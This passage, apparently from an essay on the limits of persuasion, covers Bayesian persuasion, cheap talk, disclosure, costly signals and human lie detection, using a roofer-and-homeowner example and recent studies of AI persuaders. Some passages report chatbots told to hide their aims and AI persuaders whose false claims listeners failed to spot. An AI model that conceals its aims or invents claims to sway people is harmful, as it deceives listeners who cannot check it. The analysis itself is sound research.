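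People also fall short of the theory. *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021) compared one persuader with two in a laboratory. Two persuaders together revealed more than one, and the listener earned more, but they didn't reveal everything. Adding a second AI adviser with opposing aims should therefore help a careful listener, but it doesn't guarantee the truth. If both advisers have the same aim, the listener is protected only by the p/t limit, which holds for any number of allied persuaders because the averaging rule applies to all their messages together.

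### When persuader and listener start from different priors

So far the persuader and the listener have agreed that the claim is 30% likely. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) covers the case where they openly disagree about how likely it is, as long as neither rules out any possibility and both agree on how the investigation works.

The listener still expects their beliefs after hearing the evidence to average out to their prior, but a persuader with a different prior expects a different average. Suppose the prosecutor thinks guilt is 60% likely while the judge still thinks it is 30% likely. The prosecutor estimates that the best investigation will give a "guilty" result with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 3/7, or about 77%. The judge agrees about how the investigation works but expects a "guilty" result only 60% of the time, because the judge thinks guilt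 is less likely.

The actual conviction rate depends on how many defendants are guilty. If a share r of the claims are true, the ceiling becomes:

r + (1 − r) × p(1 − t) / [t(1 − p)]

When r equals p, so that the listener is right on average, the limit reduces to p/t. When every claim is true, the limit is 100% whatever the prior, because good evidence can always persuade a wrongly sceptical Bayesian listener unless they had ruled the claim out. Using p/t as a ceiling therefore assumes that the listener's prior is about right.

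Disagreement can make persuasion worthwhile even when the listener already leans too far in the persuader's favour. In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit the bureaucrat expects from it. The benefit could be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, and expects 1.1. The more hopeful bureaucrat gives them 10%, 40% and 50%, and expects 1.7.

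The politician thinks that revealing the whole truth would probably disappoint the bureaucrat. But she can run a pilot that reveals only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. If it is, his estimate falls to 1.5. If it isn't, his estimate rises to about 1.83, because he thinks 2 is much more likely than 1. She gives the second result a 90% chance, so she expects his effort to average 1.8. He gives it only a 60% chance, so he expects an average of exactly 1.7. She expects to gain from the pilot because she thinks the result that raises his estimate is more likely than he does.

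Starting with different beliefs doesn't give the persuader any new ways to influence the listener. The same patterns of belief are possible as when they agree, and the persuader and listener differ only in how likely they think each result is. For example, if the only possibilities are guilt and innocence, and a prosecutor puts the chance of guilt at 60% while a judge puts it at 30%, the prosecutor's odds of guilt are 3.5 times the judge's. Any evidence they both see multiplies both odds by the same number, so the ratio stays at 3.5.

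### A two-sided test

The averaging rule can be used to test whether real listeners reason like this. Researchers could record how likely listeners think each claim in a set is. For each conversation, they would toss a coin to decide whether the persuader argues for or against the claim, and tell the listener about the coin toss. Afterwards, they would ask the listener again how likely the claim is.

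A coin toss carries no information about whether a claim is true. The averaging rule therefore holds separately for listeners who hear the case for the claim and those who hear the case against it, so the average belief in each group should not change. If listeners move, on average, towards the side they heard, they aren't treating the arguments as a Bayesian listener would. They may be forgetting, for instance, that a persuader on the other side would have found good arguments too.

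The listener has to know about the coin toss because people ordinarily argue for what they believe, and a well-informed person's support for a claim is some evidence for it. A listener who believes an assigned advocate is sincere could move towards the assigned side without making any mistake in probability.

The test also needs many claims, including false ones. Suppose an experimenter uses one claim that happens to be true. A persuader arguing for it with the prosecutor's best investigation will always raise the listener from 30% to 50%. A persuader arguing against it will do best to say nothing, since a listener at 30% already isn't going to act. Two perfectly Bayesian listeners will then end up 20 points apart. If the claim is false, the first listener will end up at 3/7 × 50%, or about 21%, on average, which is below the second listener's 30%. These gaps cancel out only if 30% of the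 claims that listeners rate at 30% are true. An experimenter can ensure this by using facts with known odds, such as the colour of a ball drawn from an urn.

Passing the test is weak evidence of good reasoning, because listeners who ignore everything they hear will also pass. Failing it is stronger evidence of bad reasoning, but only if the experimenter measures beliefs rather than actions. The prosecutor raises convictions from 0% to 60% without changing the judge's average belief, so the two groups can act differently even if every listener reasons perfectly.

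### Attitudes, preferences and new ideas

An answer of 70 on a 0 to 100 agreement scale doesn't necessarily mean that the person thinks the statement is 70% likely, and "taxes on inheritance are unfair" may not have a probability. Even when a statement does have one, the scale can distort the result. A listener might answer 20 when a claim seems less likely than not, and 80 otherwise. The prosecutor's investigation would raise this listener's average answer from 20 to 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20, or 56, while the average belief stayed at 30%. A shift on an agreement scale, even in both directions in a two-sided test, therefore doesn't by itself show that listeners break the rules of probability.

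Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the listener's preferences are fixed. If a persuader could make the judge care less about convicting innocent people, so that her threshold fell from one half to one third, the ceiling would rise from 60% to 90% without any new evidence about guilt. Telling a homeowner that leaks are expensive is different because it is a claim about facts. A Bayesian homeowner's estimate of the cost also follows the averaging rule, so the ceiling has to account for beliefs about both leaks and their cost. But no such rule limits how far friendship, fear or months of flattery can change what someone wants.

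Finally, the listener must be able to list the possibilities in advance. In the forum post *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist who connects the model with worries about persuasive AI doubts that this is possible in most real cases. A homeowner who has never heard of a certain kind of rot has no prior for it, so their later beliefs have nothing to average back to. The model therefore doesn't cover a persuader who introduces a new idea, even if everything the persuader says is true.

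## When the listener has no reason to trust the persuader

The prosecutor could get convictions in 60% of cases because the judge knew the prosecutor had to report whatever the investigation found. Few persuaders can bind themselves like this. A roofer who inspects a roof alone can report damp that isn't there, and the homeowner can't tell. Without a binding commitment, whether the homeowner believes the roofer depends on what other reasons the roofer can offer.

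Take 100 homeowners who start at 30% and act at 50%, and suppose that 30 of their roofs really are failing.

| What the roofer can offer | Failing roofs replaced | Sound roofs replaced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A binding promise to report the result of the best investigation | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Words alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence the homeowner can check | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| A costly signal that only an honest roofer can afford | 30 | 0 | 30 |

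The homeowners make 30 mistakes in each of the first two rows and none in the last two. Homeowners who distrust the roofer avoid replacing sound roofs, but 30 of them keep a failing roof when the roofer can offer only words.

### Cheap talk

*Cheap talk* consists of statements that a speaker can make freely and that nobody can check. If homeowners acted on the words "your roof is failing", a roofer who wants every sale would say them about every roof. Homeowners would then learn nothing about the state of their roof from hearing them.

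Cleverer wording doesn't help the roofer. If one message made the homeowner more likely to act than another, the roofer would use it for both sound and failing roofs. Every message the roofer uses must therefore work equally well. Because the homeowner's beliefs have to average 30% across those messages, the messages can't all raise the belief to 50%, so none of them works.

Words convey more information when the two sides want partly the same thing, and Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much more in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose the damaged share of a roof could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the roofer knows it. The homeowner wants to replace exactly the damaged share. The roofer wants to replace that share plus a bias, b. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the share they want replaced and the share that is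 replaced.

With a bias of 0.1, the homeowner can't believe exact figures. If they did, a roofer who found 40% damage would say 50%. But the roofer can credibly say whether the damage is below or above 30%. The homeowner replaces 15% of the roof after the first message and 65% after the second, the midpoints of the two ranges. A roofer who finds 29% damage would like the homeowner to replace 39%. The honest message falls 24 points short of that, and the only available exaggeration overshoots it by 26, so the roofer does better by being honest.

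The general rule comes from the same comparison. Let the messages divide the range at cutoffs t₁, t₂ and so on. At each cutoff, the roofer must find the messages on either side equally good, so the roofer's ideal, tⱼ + b, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

tⱼ + b = ½ × [(tⱼ₋₁ + tⱼ)/2 + (tⱼ + tⱼ₊₁)/2]

This rearranges to:

tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ = (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁) + 4b

Each range is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. For all N ranges to fit between 0 and 1, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1, which limits the number of different messages:

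| Bias | Most messages possible | Cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | none |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 |
| 0 | no limit | none needed |

The vagueness hurts the roofer too. According to *On the Price of Transparency* (2023), a persuader in this game who could commit would choose to tell the exact truth. With a bias of 0.1, the roofer's average loss would then be 0.01, compared with about 0.04 when the homeowner can believe only two messages.

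Language models reveal much more than the theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the persuader's role and collected almost 40,000 messages. The models mostly announced the true number plus their bias. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number, but one who takes the announced number at face value does exactly what the persuader wants. People in earlier laboratory games also revealed more than the theory predicts. But some of the models could play strategically. When told how many ranges the theory predicts, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages.

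### A promise that only sometimes binds

Many persuaders have some credibility without being fully committed. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a persuader who commissions a report and can sometimes tamper with it. In the homeowner's case, suppose an inspection firm usually reports what it finds but sometimes lets the roofer write the report, and the homeowner can't tell which happened.

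If the roofer writes three reports in seven, the persuader can still reach the 60% ceiling. The firm writes the other reports honestly, while the roofer condemns every roof. Bad reports then go to 30 sound roofs and all 30 failing ones, so a homeowner who gets one believes there is a 50% chance that the roof is failing, which is still enough to act on. If the roofer writes half of the reports, 35 sound roofs get bad reports, the homeowner's estimate falls to 46%, and nobody acts. A small loss of credibility can therefore take a persuader from the 60% ceiling to persuading nobody, and a homeowner who slightly overestimates the firm's credibility will act on reports that they should ignore.

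### Evidence the listener can check

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed persuaders who can withhold evidence but can't lie about it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* calls this "verifiable disclosure" and contrasts it with cheap talk. A roofer who finds rotten timber, for example, can take the homeowner up to the loft to see it.

If every failing roof has visible rot, a roofer who finds rot will always show it to the homeowner. A homeowner who sees no rot can then conclude the roof is sound, so only the 30 people with failing roofs replace them.

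The argument also works when the evidence comes in grades. Suppose inspectors grade roofers from 1 to 5, every grade is equally common, and a roofer may show the certificate or hide it. If everyone hid it, customers would assume the average grade of 3, so roofers with a 4 or 5 would gain by showing theirs. The remaining roofers average 2, so those with a 3 would gain by showing theirs too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so those with a 2 do the same. Only roofers with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing their certificates, so customers can infer that a roofer who hides the certificate has a 1.

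A persuader's silence is weaker evidence against their claim if they may have no evidence to show. If only 80% of failing roofs have visible rot, 24 homeowners in 100 act. A homeowner who sees no rot still thinks there is about an 8% chance that the roof is failing.

Real listeners don't fully follow this reasoning. In a simple disclosure game run by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, persuaders showed favourable information and hid unfavourable information, and their guesses about how listeners would respond were accurate on average. Many listeners weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown, unless they got repeated feedback.

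A homeowner who makes the mistake of ignoring a roofer's silence keeps their original estimate of the chance that the roof will fail. This doesn't help the roofer if that estimate is 30%. But if it is 60%, the roofer can say nothing about a sound roof and still get the job.

A persuader can also mislead by showing some genuine evidence and hiding the rest. Suppose the roofer takes ten independent readings and shows the homeowner only one damp one. A sound roof has a 20% chance of giving a damp reading each time, so it would give at least one in ten readings 89% of the time. A failing roof almost always would, so the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.1. A homeowner who knows the roofer took ten readings moves from 30% to 32%, but one who thinks there was only one moves to 56% and replaces the roof.

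### Costly signals

A *costly signal* is an act that is believable because a dishonest persuader would lose more by doing it than an honest one. The economist Michael Spence explained education this way in 1973. Suppose employers will pay $40,000 more to workers they believe to be able, and a degree takes effort worth $30,000 to an able worker and $50,000 to a less able one. Only able workers will find the degree worth getting, so employers can identify them by it even if it teaches them nothing.

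A guarantee can do the same for the roofer. Suppose the roofer makes $2,000 on each job and promises to pay $5,000 if the old roof turns out to have been sound. An honest roofer who is wrong 5% of the time expects to pay $250 per job. A dishonest one whom customers catch 80% of the time expects to pay $4,000, which is more than he makes on the job. Only honest roofers therefore offer the guarantee, and 30 homeowners in 100 act.

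The guarantee stops separating the two if dishonest roofers can escape most claims, perhaps by closing the company and reopening under another name. Once faking costs less than $2,000, some of them will offer the guarantee too. If roofers keep using it, the outcome settles where a guaranteed roof is exactly 50% likely to be failing and homeowners accept just often enough for faking to break even:

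| Cost of faking the guarantee | Share of guaranteed offers that homeowners accept | Share of all homeowners who act |
|---|---|---|
| More than $2,000 | 100% | 30% |
| $1,600 | 80% | 48% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 30% |
| $400 | 20% | 12% |

Making the signal slightly easier to fake increases total persuasion, because dishonest roofers benefit from the credibility of honest ones. If faking gets easier still, the signal becomes cheap talk and homeowners stop acting on it.

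### When writing no longer shows effort

Readers could once infer from a long, well-informed letter that the writer had spent time on their situation, which suggested some commitment or competence. They can no longer infer this, because an AI can produce the same letter in seconds.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured the effect on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short coding jobs and send a written proposal with each bid. They analysed about 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024 and scored many of the proposals on how closely they fitted the job. They estimated effort from how long each worker took to apply after opening the advertisement.

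Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals and were more likely to complete the job well. Employers valued this signal enough that a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by about $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. The average application took only about a minute and a half.

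After language models became common, proposals' average tailoring scores rose while the time spent writing them fell. Among the applications that employers considered, the value of a more tailored proposal dropped to between $11 and $15. Tailoring also stopped predicting whether the worker would do the job well. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones took less time to write.

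Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a model rather than from observed hiring after ChatGPT's release, but they suggest how much employers had learned from a minute or two of writing.

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants. The applicants didn't get more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

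Honest persuaders can respond by putting more work into their message. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants of high and low ability who can buy help from an AI. Because weaker applicants gain more from the help, a small improvement in a letter no longer shows that an applicant is able, and a stronger applicant may need a much larger improvement, which takes more work. The extra work can outweigh the time that AI saves, even if employers still learn exactly who is able. Persuaders can instead offer evidence that AI can't easily fake, such as a supervised work trial. Employers seem to be moving in this direction. Vaccari reports that *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found them relying more on work histories.

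In persuasion generally, AI gives persuaders unearned credibility as long as listeners still associate long, personal messages with effort. Once listeners adjust, they will place little trust in such messages, even those that a person spent an evening writing.

### Telling people that an AI wrote it

Telling listeners that a message comes from an AI may not make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans, who each read an AI-written message about one of four policies. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone told that an AI was the author believed it. Older people were an exception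 and responded less to messages labeled as AI-written than to those labeled as human-written. The researchers had chosen little-known policies on which people's views were easy to change.

Labels affect what people think of the source. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), warning people that an AI tended to flatter its users slightly lowered their trust in it but had little effect on whether its advice swayed them. This gap between trust and influence may explain why earlier results conflicted. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label, but those judgments don't show whether the arguments changed their minds.

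An AI label can also keep people from engaging at all. *Is that your best effort?*, an analysis of eight advertising studies summarised by the trade publication MediaCat UK, found that disclosing AI use cut the share of people who clicked on an advertisement by 2.23 percentage points. People took the label as a sign of low effort, and the effect was stronger for handmade products. Labels may even mislead people. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports an experiment by Teng Lin in which labels made true posts less credible and false ones more credible.

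The cheap-talk model suggests a reason for the weak effects. How far a listener should discount a claim depends on what the persuader wants, and "AI-generated" doesn't reveal that. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the two kinds of information separately. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy:

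| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The same label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

People learned almost nothing from the AI label, since at least 98% of every group knew that they had talked to a chatbot. The instructions revealed which side the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and that it had orders to hide its aim. The experiment can't show which of these details mattered most. The remaining 6.3-point shift also doesn't prove that people were gullible, because the chatbot argued from facts and evidence, which can be worth considering even when the source is biased.

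Disclosure also depends on the persuader being honest about its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want statements of purpose to be binding and open to audit, which would add some of the commitment that cheap talk lacks.

### Reputation over repeated dealings

A persuader who will need to persuade the same listener again has a reason to be honest. Suppose a roofer inspects houses for a landlord, and 30% of the roofs are failing. An honest roofer whom the landlord trusts sells a roof on 30% of visits. Lying about a sound roof gains one extra sale today. If the landlord always finds out and never believes the roofer again, the roofer loses an average of 0.3 sales for every future visit. Honesty therefore produces more sales if the roofer expects at least four more visits.

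The roofer must expect at least seven more visits if the landlord discovers only half of the lies, and at least 67 if the landlord discovers one in twenty. The landlord must also carry out the threat. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies repeated dealings in which both sides can reconsider a punishment that would hurt them both. A landlord might reconsider, for example, when the only other roofer in town is worse.

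An AI system that advises millions of people under one name has a lot to lose from a public lie, and many listeners who might discover it, while a throwaway account has nothing to lose. Even a long record of honesty protects the listener only against lies that would gain the speaker less than the record is worth. If one particular lie is worth 100 ordinary sales, the roofer needs at least 334 future visits to make honesty worthwhile, and would be willing to spend years giving honest advice about gutters to get the chance to tell that lie.

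### Are people wary by default?

In these models, a listener with no reason to trust the speaker doesn't change their mind. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much closer to this than is commonly assumed. He reasons that communication would not have lasted if listening had usually harmed our ancestors, so people must have evolved ways to filter what they hear. They do this through what he calls "open vigilance", which means comparing a claim with what they already believe, weighing the arguments, and considering whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. He thinks being distracted or tired makes people harder to persuade, because they fall back on rejecting whatever doesn't fit their beliefs.

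Some psychologists think people believe what they are told by default. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues in the early 1990s, people who were interrupted while reading false statements often later took those statements to be true. Mercier replies that the participants had no prior opinion on the matters in question, and that people quickly reject false statements when they know something about the subject. The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people usually accept what they hear without considering deception, and that this serves them well because most people are honest most of the time. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian objects to the evolutionary argument on related grounds. People are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, so communication may have remained useful because speakers were mostly honest, with little help from listeners' vigilance.

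The experiments on disclosure fit a weaker version of Mercier's view, in which people discount a persuader's claims when they are told the persuader's aims but are slower to infer those aims themselves. Every participant in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study knew that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, which was already a good reason for caution. Reading the instructions given to the chatbot still halved the chatbot's effect.

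## How well people detect lies

A listener who can't check a claim may still try to judge whether the persuader is lying. Psychologists have tested this ability since at least 1941 and found that people have very little of it. If people were good at it, a roofer wouldn't need to offer a guarantee to show he was honest, and arguing well wouldn't help him if he was lying.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 published and unpublished reports. In these experiments, strangers judged on the spot whether people were lying or telling the truth, without training or aids such as a polygraph. There were 24,483 judges and 6,651 messages. A typical judge saw 16 messages of just under a minute each. Usually half were lies, so guessing would give a score of 50%.

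The judges were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies, so they believed slightly more than half of the lies.

### What an impression of honesty is worth

These figures give a likelihood ratio for each verdict. Suppose a roofer says that the roof is failing, and the homeowner listens carefully to judge whether he is honest. Homeowners with average skill would believe 61% of true claims and 53% of false ones, so a verdict of "honest" has a ratio of 61/53, or about 1.15. A verdict of "lying" has a ratio of 39/47, or about 0.83.

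| Estimate before judging the roofer | After deciding he is honest | After deciding he is lying |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 26% |
| 50% | 54% | 45% |
| 80% | 82% | 77% |

The homeowner who starts at 30% needs a ratio of 2.3 to act, far more than the roofer's honest manner provides. Judging whether the roofer is lying hardly protects a trusting homeowner either. Someone who starts at 80% and then decides that the roofer is lying should still think the roof is probably failing. With a threshold of 50%, the judgment should change the decision only for homeowners who start between about 46% and 55%.

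Few homeowners know how poorly they judge honesty. A homeowner who rejects every roofer who seems dishonest will turn away 47% of the liars, but also 39% of the honest roofers.

Bond and DePaulo point out that people's ability to detect lies looks better when measured in standard deviations. On average, people judge truths to be more truthful than lies by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than most effects in social psychology. A difference of that size makes it easy to show that people can detect lies at all, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to believe one statement.

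### Who does better, and when

Average accuracy varies little from one experiment to another. After allowing for chance, Bond and DePaulo estimate that the true average has a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points across studies. The averages for groups of judges ranged from 31% to 73%, but the extreme results came mostly from small studies.

Seeing the speaker's face barely helps people detect lies. Judges who watched video without sound were right about 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for those who only heard the speaker and 54% for those who saw and heard the speaker. In experiments that compared formats directly, people who read a transcript did better than people who watched silent video, and not significantly worse than those who could hear the speaker. Not seeing a face is therefore only a small disadvantage for someone reading a chatbot's messages.

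In controlled experiments, people judged a speaker more truthful when they talked with the speaker than when they watched someone else do so, but they were no better at telling lies from truths. Lies were slightly harder to catch when the speaker had time to prepare them.

Police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and other supposed experts were no better at telling lies from truth than ordinary people who judged the same messages. Across the wider literature, the experts were somewhat more suspicious, but suspicion alone leads people to catch more lies and also to disbelieve more true statements.

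A few people gifted at detecting lies could still exist among the thousands of average ones, and an organisation could put them in charge of important decisions. Bond and DePaulo looked for them in a later analysis. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best individual scores were about 75%, no higher than guessing would have produced. High scores are easy to get by luck on short tests. If people tossed a coin for each of 16 messages, about one in 26 would get at least 12 (75%) right.

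### Why training helps so little

People might fail because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs to find. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, separated the two explanations with a method called a lens model. It breaks accuracy down into three parts:

accuracy = strength of the cues × consistency of the judges × match between them

The strength of the cues is how well a speaker's words and behaviour, taken together, predict whether the speaker is lying. Consistency is how well the same cues predict the judges' verdicts. The match is how closely the pattern that judges respond to resembles the pattern that reveals lies. All of these are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The estimates were:

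0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The cues people use to judge whether someone is lying already almost perfectly match the cues that indicate lying. Teaching people exactly which cues to use would raise this match from 0.93 to 1, but accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. If they also applied the cues with perfect consistency, accuracy would still reach only 0.36. Stronger cues would help more. In studies of other kinds of judgement, the cues have an average strength of 0.80, and with cues that strong, people would reach 0.47 without getting any better at using them.

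Hartwig and Bond inferred the match from the other numbers because no study had measured it directly. Their calculation assumes that errors in predicting lies are unrelated to errors in predicting verdicts. If the errors are as related as they are in other fields, the match would fall to between 0.73 and 0.86. That would leave more room for training, but weak cues would still be the main problem.

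The high match is surprising because people are so bad at describing the signs of lying. In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief in 51 of them was that liars avoid eye contact, which isn't a valid sign. Levine (2018) notes that lessons in reading such nonverbal cues are easy to buy online. But Hartwig and Bond found that eye contact has little influence on people's verdicts. People mostly suspect speakers who seem incompetent or ambivalent, or whose stories are implausible and short of detail. Liars do give slightly fewer details, but people give this weak sign too much weight.

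Training has produced small gains at best. In one experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe, people got slightly better at detecting lies after learning real cues, and also after learning cues the researchers had made up. The training may have only made them try harder.

These findings are about human speakers. A language model that writes fluent, detailed and confident text will show few of the signs that make people suspicious, whether its claims are true or false.

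### Believing by default

In *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine (2014) argues that people do well to believe most of what they hear. Levine offers the theory as an alternative to theories about nervous liars, and proposes that people presume honesty until something gives them a reason not to. Levine accepts that this leaves them open to an occasional lie.

Bond and DePaulo's averages show why it helps to presume that people are telling the truth. Suppose that one statement in ten is a lie. Someone who believed all of 1,000 statements would be right about 900 of them, while someone who judged each one with average skill would be right about only 596. Of the 398 statements the second person called lies, 351 would be true. This advantage is hard to see in experiments because they usually contain as many lies as truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines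 the meta-analysis with this problem in mind.

The calculation counts every mistake equally, though, and believing one lie about a roof can do more harm than doubting a hundred true remarks about the weather. Liars can also choose when to lie, and Bond and DePaulo expect them to prefer settings where people are most trusting. A presumption of honesty that works well on average can therefore fail when a persuader has the most to gain.

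A rival theory, the adaptive lie detector account, holds that people do weigh the evidence, in a roughly Bayesian way. Levine and Street compare the two theories in *Lie–truth judgments* and find that they propose very different mental processes but make many of the same predictions about behaviour. Both theories hold that people will usually believe a false statement that gives them no reason for doubt, and this agreement matters more for estimating a ceiling on persuasion than the difference between them.

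### What laboratory lies leave out

Critics object that most laboratory lies are trivial. A student who lies about an opinion has little to fear, while a murderer or a fraudster might show signs of stress. Researchers have responded by studying murderers' lies, lies to lovers and lies during criminal interrogations. Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy in such studies stays within a few points of 50%.

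Higher stakes for the speaker may even mislead the judge. In experiments that varied motivation, people detected lies slightly more often when the speaker was motivated. But across all the studies, motivated speakers looked less honest whether or not they were lying, and judges were no more accurate. An honest roofer who badly needs the work may look as anxious as a dishonest one.

A better objection is that experiments remove the information people normally use. The judges don't know what the speaker stands to gain, can't ask anyone else, and have to answer at once. Experimenters also make everyone lie, including people who rarely would. Bond and DePaulo accept this criticism. They cite a 2002 study by Park and colleagues, who asked people how they had discovered a lie. People rarely mentioned how the liar had behaved while lying. They had usually found out days, weeks or months later, from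 physical evidence or other people.

This study can't show how many lies people eventually discover, because nobody can describe a lie they still believe. It does suggest the 54% figure underestimates how well people detect lies when they have time and other sources. The delay is a serious weakness when the listener's decision is hard to reverse. A homeowner who learns the truth from a neighbour in the spring has already paid for the new roof. Waiting a week before signing allows time for a second opinion. If a surveyor gives the right answer nine times in ten, the likelihood ratio is 9, and the homeowner's estimate moves from 30% to either 79% or 5%, depending on the surveyor's answer.

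### Questions that use what the listener knows

A listener can also make liars easier to catch by asking better questions. In a 2005 experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe, all the participants touched a briefcase, but only some stole a wallet from it. When the interviewer began by revealing that the participants' fingerprints were on the briefcase, both the thieves and the innocent people had a plausible explanation, such as having moved it while looking for something, and observers couldn't tell them apart. When the interviewer kept the fingerprints secret and asked whether they had seen or touched a briefcase, many thieves said they hadn't been near it, which the fingerprints contradicted.

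The question works because an innocent person has no reason to hide an innocent fact, while a liar has to guess what the interviewer knows. Suppose a roofer says that the timbers are rotten, and the homeowner, who knows that nobody has opened the loft hatch in years, asks whether the roofer has been up there. If, for illustration, half of dishonest roofers and 5% of honest ones would say yes, that answer lowers the homeowner's estimate that the roofer is honest from 30% to about 4%, while a "no" raises it to about 45%. The homeowner therefore learns far more from this one question than from studying the roofer's manner.

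Other methods make lying harder. In a 2008 experiment, people told their stories in reverse order, and observers became better at spotting the false ones. This relies on the liar's limited attention, so it may not work on a language model, for which reversing a false story isn't obviously harder than reversing a true one. Keeping a known fact secret should work on any persuader who doesn't have that fact, but it is less useful if the persuader has read the homeowner's emails or the homeowner has already told a chatbot everything about the house.

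### False claims in conversations with AI

The contests between AI and expert humans test more directly whether people notice when an AI persuader is wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues ran an automated fact-checker over what the persuaders wrote, and afterwards asked listeners whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense of being lied to, so differences in accuracy explained about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion.

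Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. They were just as strongly associated with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot from the conversation, so listeners had no reason to treat that feeling as a sign of accuracy.

The result has some weaknesses. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't randomly assign persuaders to tell the truth or make things up, so accurate and inaccurate claims may have differed in other ways that affected how persuasive they were. Any mistakes by the fact-checker would also tend to make the correlation look smaller than it was. And a false claim may be an error rather than a lie, although the question covered making things up as well as lying. The finding still fits decades of research on human liars, and the listeners here had a harder task because they had to notice false claims mixed in with true ones rather than judge a single statement.

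Checking every claim is rarely practical. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, which lasted around 14 minutes. At two minutes per claim, checking them all would take well over an hour. Checking a few at random can expose a careless persuader. If 7 of the 37 claims are false, five random checks have a 67% chance of finding at least one. If the persuader tells only one lie, the chance falls to 14%.

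A listener with little time should therefore check the claims that would change the decision, rather than the ones that are easiest to look up. The homeowner gains little by confirming the average life of a slate roof if the case for replacing it rests on rotten timbers that only the roofer has seen. The check also has to come from an independent source, because if the same AI says it told the truth, that claim needs checking too.

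## How far argument from evidence can go

Persuasion has two upper bounds, one for argument that gives reasons a listener can inspect and one for manipulation. A homeowner who can't tell whether a roofer is lying can still ask for his reasons and examine them. If the roofer says only true things that the homeowner can check, his influence depends on the facts. He can persuade the homeowner of things the facts don't support if he is willing to use tricks or fear.

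### Where argument ends and manipulation begins

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasive AI, adopts a philosophical account from Susser and colleagues in which influence is manipulative when it is hidden. People who discover that they have been manipulated feel "played". Rational persuasion, by contrast, uses arguments that anyone can examine, so the people it persuades understand why they changed their minds.

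On a second account, manipulation bypasses the listener's reasoning. The philosopher Robert Noggle developed a third, on which a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty attitude, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger.

Suppose a roof really is failing and its owner is too relaxed about it. The roofer says, "I'm going to show you a photograph of a child hurt by a falling ceiling, because fright gets people to act." The homeowner looks, panics and signs without a thought for the damp readings. The roofer hid nothing, so the first account finds no manipulation. The second does, because panic did the work. The third doesn't, because the fear fits the danger. The accounts divide differently if we change the details:

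| What the roofer does | Hidden influence? | Bypasses reasoning? | Faulty attitude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a frightening photograph; the roof is failing | No | Yes | No |
| Announces a frightening photograph; the roof is sound | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shows one damp reading out of ten; the roof is sound | Yes | No | Yes |

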